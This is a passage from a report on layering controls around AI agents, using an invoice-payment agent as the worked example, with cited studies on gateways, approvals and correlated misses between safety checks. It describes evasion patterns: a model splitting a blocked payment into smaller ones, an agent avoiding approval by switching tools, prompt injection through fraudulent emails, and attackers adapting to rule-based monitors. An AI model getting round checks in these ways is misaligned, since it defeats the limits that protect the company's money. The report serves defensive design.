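The two designs differ less in practice than they seem to, because in Tallam's design an action doesn't go ahead if it conflicts with the constraints of a system that has to carry it out, so a bank could still refuse a payment. They differ more in what they trust. Tallam places the decision point next to the agent for speed, possibly in the same process, and the design doesn't cover attacks on it. Tallam acknowledges that an attacker who took it over would control every decision. In Narasimha's design, such an attacker would still have to get past the API server.

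None of the three designs comes with evidence that it prevents losses in a real company. Tallam built the core of the decision software and tested it with a simulated agent and simulated systems. The software calculated an agent's permissions correctly for all 5,000 random chains of delegation and took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds per decision on average. The tests exposed a weakness in chained logs like the one in Microsoft's toolkit. When Tallam deleted one record at random, the chain failed to reveal the deletion in 11.8% of trials, because no later record refers to the last one and it can be removed without breaking the chain. Regularly certifying the newest record raised detection to 100%. Koch gives a worked example but no tests, and Narasimha analyses four attacks without reporting measurements.

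### Rules for placing a control

The following rules draw on these designs and on the evidence about clients, providers and middleware. We put them together for this report, and nobody has tested them as a set.

- The layer that has the knowledge supplies the facts.
- The party that answers for the outcome writes the rule.
- Enforcement sits where the action can't avoid it.
- Each function has one owner and, where harm is irreversible, a second check.
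- A layer closer to the action may tighten a rule but not loosen it.

The finance director writes the rule that the company pays only open invoices, because the company bears the loss from a wrong payment. The accounting system supplies the facts, because it records which invoices are open. A component on the only route to the bank enforces the rule. A single layer doing all three jobs would lack the knowledge, authority or position to do at least one of them properly.

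A single owner prevents each party from assuming that another is doing the checking. Actions such as payments need a second check because finding a mistake afterwards may not bring the money back, but looking up a balance doesn't need one.

Under the last rule, an action goes ahead only if the user, the organisation, the provider and the tool server all allow it:

permitted actions = user ∩ organisation ∩ provider ∩ tool server

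Suppose the bookkeeper approves eleven payments, the company allows payments of up to 5,000 dollars, the bank pays whatever the balance covers, and the provider allows whatever its terms and classifiers don't block. The agent may then make only those of the eleven that are within the limit, covered by the balance and not blocked by the provider. Tallam applies the same principle to delegation, so that an agent has only the powers that everyone before it in the chain also holds.

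No party can approve what another has excluded. The finance director can still raise the company's limit, but only by changing the rule itself, so that the change is open and recorded.

### Who does what for the invoice agent

The company adds a payment tool, a small program that it runs between the gateway and the bank. The tool holds the bank key and accepts calls only from the gateway. Narasimha also keeps credentials in the tool servers behind the gateway. A thief who copied the keys stored in the gateway would not get the bank key, but an attacker who controlled the running gateway could still send payment calls.

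| Function | Who writes the rule | Owner | Backup | Information passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent elicitation | Bookkeeper | Client | A second employee confirms unusual payments | Approved list of invoices, accounts and amounts, with a run number and deadline |
| Permissions | Administrator | Gateway | The bank's restrictions on the agent's credential | Identity of the agent and of the person it acts for |
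| Budgets | Finance director | Gateway | Spending caps at both providers and a daily limit at the bank | Run number, amount reserved and actual cost |
| Validation | Accounts department | Payment tool | The bank's own checks, then monthly reconciliation | Invoice status, account on file and the bank's reply |
| Central policy | Finance director | Gateway | A payment limit at the bank | Rule number, version and decision |

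The gateway owns three of the five functions, so the backups for those three are at the bank and the model providers, where a fault in the gateway can't disable them. The providers own none of the functions, because the company can't write the providers' safeguards or check how they work.

The 5,000-dollar limit is now set in both the gateway and the bank, and the two settings could end up different. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, suggests keeping one document with a permanent number for each rule. Tests, gateway settings and logs cite that number, but the document contains no references back to them. If the finance director lowers the limit to 4,000 dollars, the administrator can search for the rule's number and find every place that needs updating. Song illustrates the method with two examples but reports no controlled experiment.

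### A normal payment

On Monday, the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoices due this week. The client prompts the bookkeeper about the disputed invoice, and the bookkeeper leaves it out. The client then builds a list from the accounting records, not the suppliers' emails. The list contains eleven invoices totalling 38,400 dollars, each with its number, account and amount. The bookkeeper approves the list, and the client sends it to the gateway.

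One of these invoices is for $3,200. The model proposes the payment and the client forwards it. The gateway confirms that the agent is acting for the bookkeeper, that the payment is on the list, and that it is below the $5,000 limit. It also reserves $3,200 from the daily payment budget. The payment tool then looks up the invoice in the accounts. If the invoice is open and the account and amount match, the tool marks it "payment in progress" and instructs the bank.

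That mark solves the lost-reply problem. If the model proposes the same payment again, the payment tool finds the mark, rejects the repeat, and then checks with the bank what happened to the first payment.

A failed lookup needs its own rule. Song distinguishes between a search that succeeded but found nothing, a search that failed, and a result that is out of date. If the accounting system doesn't respond, the payment tool must not treat the invoice as unpaid. It has to stop and report which fact is missing.

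After the bookkeeper approves the list, the model has little left to decide. Ordinary code could send all eleven payments, so a hostile email that the agent reads later would have no payment decision to influence. The company would still use the model for work that requires interpretation, such as matching an unclear invoice to an order.

### A 7,000-dollar invoice

An invoice for 7,000 dollars is above the limit, so the gateway blocks the payment even if the bookkeeper approves it. The client can keep a copy of the limit to warn the bookkeeper immediately, but the gateway enforces the limit using its own copy. The finance director can pay the invoice on the bank's website, as long as the bank's 5,000-dollar limit applies to the agent's credential and not to the whole account.

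If the model responds to the refusal by proposing two payments of 3,500 dollars, each is below the limit, but the payment tool refuses both because neither matches the invoice amount.

Tallam describes the same problem with a customer-support agent that needs approval for large refunds but could give several small credits instead. Tallam therefore ties the approval requirement to the ability to give money away, whichever tool the agent uses. This stops the agent from avoiding approval by switching tools, but as described it would also send every small refund to a person. For invoices, matching each payment to the full amount gives similar protection without the extra approval requests.

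The company might prefer to let a person approve larger payments, as in Koch's purchasing example, and the finance director would then have to be that person. Narasimha's gateway gives each approval an expiry time and ties it to a fingerprint of the exact tool and arguments, so an approval to pay 7,000 dollars to one supplier could not be used for any other payment.

### A changed bank account

An email announces that a supplier has changed banks. The agent can't tell from the email whether it is genuine. The company lets the agent read supplier records but not change them. If the model proposes a payment to the new account, the gateway finds that the account isn't on the approved list. If the gateway missed this, the payment tool would find that the account doesn't match the one on file.

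The client then reports the mismatch, but the bookkeeper shouldn't settle it alone. Song distinguishes asking the user to clarify an unclear request from sending a risky decision to an accountable person. Here the request was clear and the risk is fraud, so one employee calls the supplier on a number already in the company's records, and a second updates the account. The bookkeeper then approves a new list.

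Tallam describes a similar case, a bank agent that can transfer money and change payee details. A session rule blocks the dangerous combination of reading an account and then changing a payee. A person must also approve each transfer beforehand, since nobody can reliably undo a completed one. That may suit a bank, but at the invoice company, one approved list with questions only about exceptions takes less of the bookkeeper's attention.

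This division fails if the fraudster deceives both employees. Only the payment limit and the daily cap would then limit the loss.

### An exhausted budget

Suppose the agent has made seven of the eleven payments and the run has cost 19.10 dollars in model use. The next model call could cost up to 1.50 dollars, which would bring the total to 20.60. The gateway refuses the call because it reserves the maximum cost in advance.

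The refusal must not interrupt a payment that is already under way. The payment tool finishes it without using the model and records the result. The client then shows the bookkeeper which seven invoices the company has paid and which four remain. It has to take this from the payment tool's records because it can no longer get a summary from the model.

Starting another run would provide another 20 dollars. That would help finish the four payments, but a client that restarted automatically could spend without limit, so the company needs a rule about who may start a second run, or a daily cap on model charges across all runs.

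An agent that runs out of budget on a long list may only need a larger budget, but one that repeated a refused payment thirty times is stuck in a loop. Narasimha proposes a circuit breaker that stops an agent after repeated refusals or failed attempts and hands the case to a person. For the invoice agent, a limit of three refusals per invoice would probably stop such a loop long before it cost 20 dollars.

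### Removing one layer at a time

Without the client's questions and the approved list, the company has no record of what the bookkeeper wanted. The agent could pay the disputed invoice, because the invoice is open, below the limit and payable to an account on file. A payment to the fraudster's account would still fail the payment tool's check.

If the company switched to a model without the provider's safeguards, hostile emails would probably change the agent's proposals more often. The limits in the gateway, the payment tool and the bank would work as before. But the company would lose a chance to notice that a well-formed invoice was forged, and any warning based on attacks against other customers.

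Without the gateway, the payment tool would have to accept calls directly from the clients. The bank would still refuse a 7,000-dollar payment and enforce the daily limit. But the company would lose the 20-dollar limit across both providers, the comparison with the approved list, and the record that links a person's request to a payment.

Without the payment tool's checks, the gateway would still catch an account or amount that differed from the approved list, but it wouldn't detect that an employee had paid the invoice by hand after the bookkeeper approved the list. A repeated payment could also go through.

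Removing the bank's limits changes nothing on an ordinary day, but without them, anyone who stole the bank key or took over the payment tool could empty the account. The limits cap the theft at 5,000 dollars per payment and 50,000 per day. A company that judged controls by how often they refuse something might remove the one that matters most in the worst case.

Narasimha proposes a test that the company can run on this division. For each enforcement point, testers disable the layers above it and confirm that it stops the harmful action on its own. With a test account at the bank, the company could switch off the gateway's limit and try to pay 6,000 dollars. If the payment went through, the bank would not be enforcing its limit.

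One of Narasimha's examples shows why this is worth doing. The sample rule for the API server applies only to requests from the area of the cluster that holds the agents, but in the full design a tool server in a different area makes the changes. Anyone who copied the sample without extending it would have a second check that didn't cover calls coming through the gateway. Narasimha's component list calls for rules that cover the tool servers' identities, but the sample rule doesn't cover them.

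### When a second check helps

Suppose one check misses 17% of bad actions, as Claude Code's classifier does, and another misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss

0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017, or 1.7%.

If the first check also misses everything that the second one misses, the combined miss rate is 10%. Of 1,000 bad actions, 100 would get through, compared with 17 in the earlier case, and the company would get no more protection from both checks than from the second alone.

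Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 1,119 agent actions, of which a correct system should block 560. The study compared a set of 174 text-matching rules with language models acting as judges. Two results show how much the choice of partner matters:

| Pair of checks | Missed separately | Expected if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
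| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two models together missed almost five times as many actions as independent errors would predict. The rules and the model together missed close to the predicted number, but they missed only seven actions, so the true miss rate could be between about 0.5% and 2.6%. Yang's further tests could not establish that the errors were independent.

The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and added missing rules after testing on the other. On the third collection, which covered cloud systems that the rules weren't written for, they missed 52.9%. The study also didn't include attackers who adapted to the checks. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

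Improving one check doesn't necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting cases it sent to a person as misses. But when combined with any three of the models, the larger rule set caught nothing that the smaller one hadn't. A company should therefore ask a vendor which mistakes made by the company's existing system the new product would catch, not just how accurate the product is.

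Other research supports the finding about models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models classifying texts provided about as much information as two independent ones. On 5.1% of the items, all nine were wrong, far more often than independent errors could explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Yang, however, found no clear advantage in choosing judges from different companies. For the invoice agent, a comparison with the accounting records is therefore likely to be a more useful second check than another model reading the same email.

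The value of a check that sends cases to a person depends on whether the action is held until that person reviews it. One of Yang's models missed 1.4% of bad actions if its requests for human review counted as successes, but 9.8% if they didn't. If the gateway holds a suspicious payment until an employee reviews it in the morning, the payment can't go out overnight, but if the gateway only sends an alert, the payment goes through.

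A second copy of a rule in ordinary code serves as a backup. The 5,000-dollar limit at the bank catches nothing that a working gateway would miss, but it protects the company if the gateway fails or an attacker bypasses it. It doesn't help if the finance director enters 50,000 in both places by mistake, so a different person should test each copy with a payment that it should block.

Every additional check can also stop legitimate payments. If four parties each wrongly refuse 0.5% of them independently, about 2% fail. A company with 2,000 invoices a month would have about 40 failed payments to sort out. This is a good reason to reserve second checks for irreversible actions.

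### One user with one client

A self-employed bookkeeper with one client, one provider and one bank account can use a simpler division. The client asks the bookkeeper questions and displays each unusual payment. The bank enforces a per-payment limit and a daily limit. A spending cap at the provider covers all model use on the account, because there is no second provider. The bookkeeper writes all the rules and is responsible for the outcome.

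New middleware would add little here. It would save no work, since there is only one set of client rules. The bank also already provides a limit that the agent can't change. A separate bank account that holds only this week's money would reduce the possible loss further without new software.

The bookkeeper does need to have important limits enforced outside the model. *ActPlane* (2026), which examined 64 software projects, notes that developers often write rules for agents in plain-language instruction files. A model may fail to follow such a file, so a limit on payments belongs at the bank, and a ban on changing certain files belongs in the client's settings or the operating system.

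*ActPlane* enforces rules in the operating system, beneath the client. This helps with an agent that can run scripts, because a single tool call may start a program that accesses many files. The invoice agent, which has no command line, needs it less. The case for middleware is stronger if the bookkeeper adds a second provider or uses several clients.

### An organisation with many agents

A larger organisation has to decide which rules each agent's own checkpoint should apply and which need a shared one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes using both. A sidecar beside each agent checks the agent's permissions and removes personal data, then forwards the call to a central gateway that handles budgets and links the records of different agents. The gateway provides the shared counter that the sidecar design by Tran and colleagues doesn't describe, but a gateway outage would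 still stop every call.

According to the guide, a gateway can't apply rules to what an agent reads from its memory or does inside a sandbox, so those controls have to stay on the machine. Surapani and colleagues write that one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation is how to limit the combined effect of actions that are each permitted separately. An organisation that needs a daily cap across fifty agents should therefore test the shared counter before relying on it.

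The amount of human review can vary with the action. Narasimha lets agents read and prepare changes automatically, requires approval for direct changes to live systems, and prohibits deletion there. In a finance department, all agents could read invoices and prepare payment lists, only some could pay from an approved list, and none could delete supplier records. The organisation could apply these categories to a new agent without first writing a full set of rules for it.

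Each department should keep authority over its own systems. The finance director decides who may pay suppliers, and the personnel department decides who may read employee files, even if both sets of rules run in the same gateway. The team that operates the gateway should have the right to tighten a department's rule in an emergency, but not to relax one to keep an agent running.

Introducing all of this at once would be difficult. Tallam recommends starting with a check just before a tool call takes effect, because all agent software lets a company add one there, while little of it lets outside software inspect the agent's plan. The organisation should first check the calls that could cause irreversible harm, which in the finance department are payments and changes to suppliers' bank details. It can add checks at earlier stages as its clients support them.
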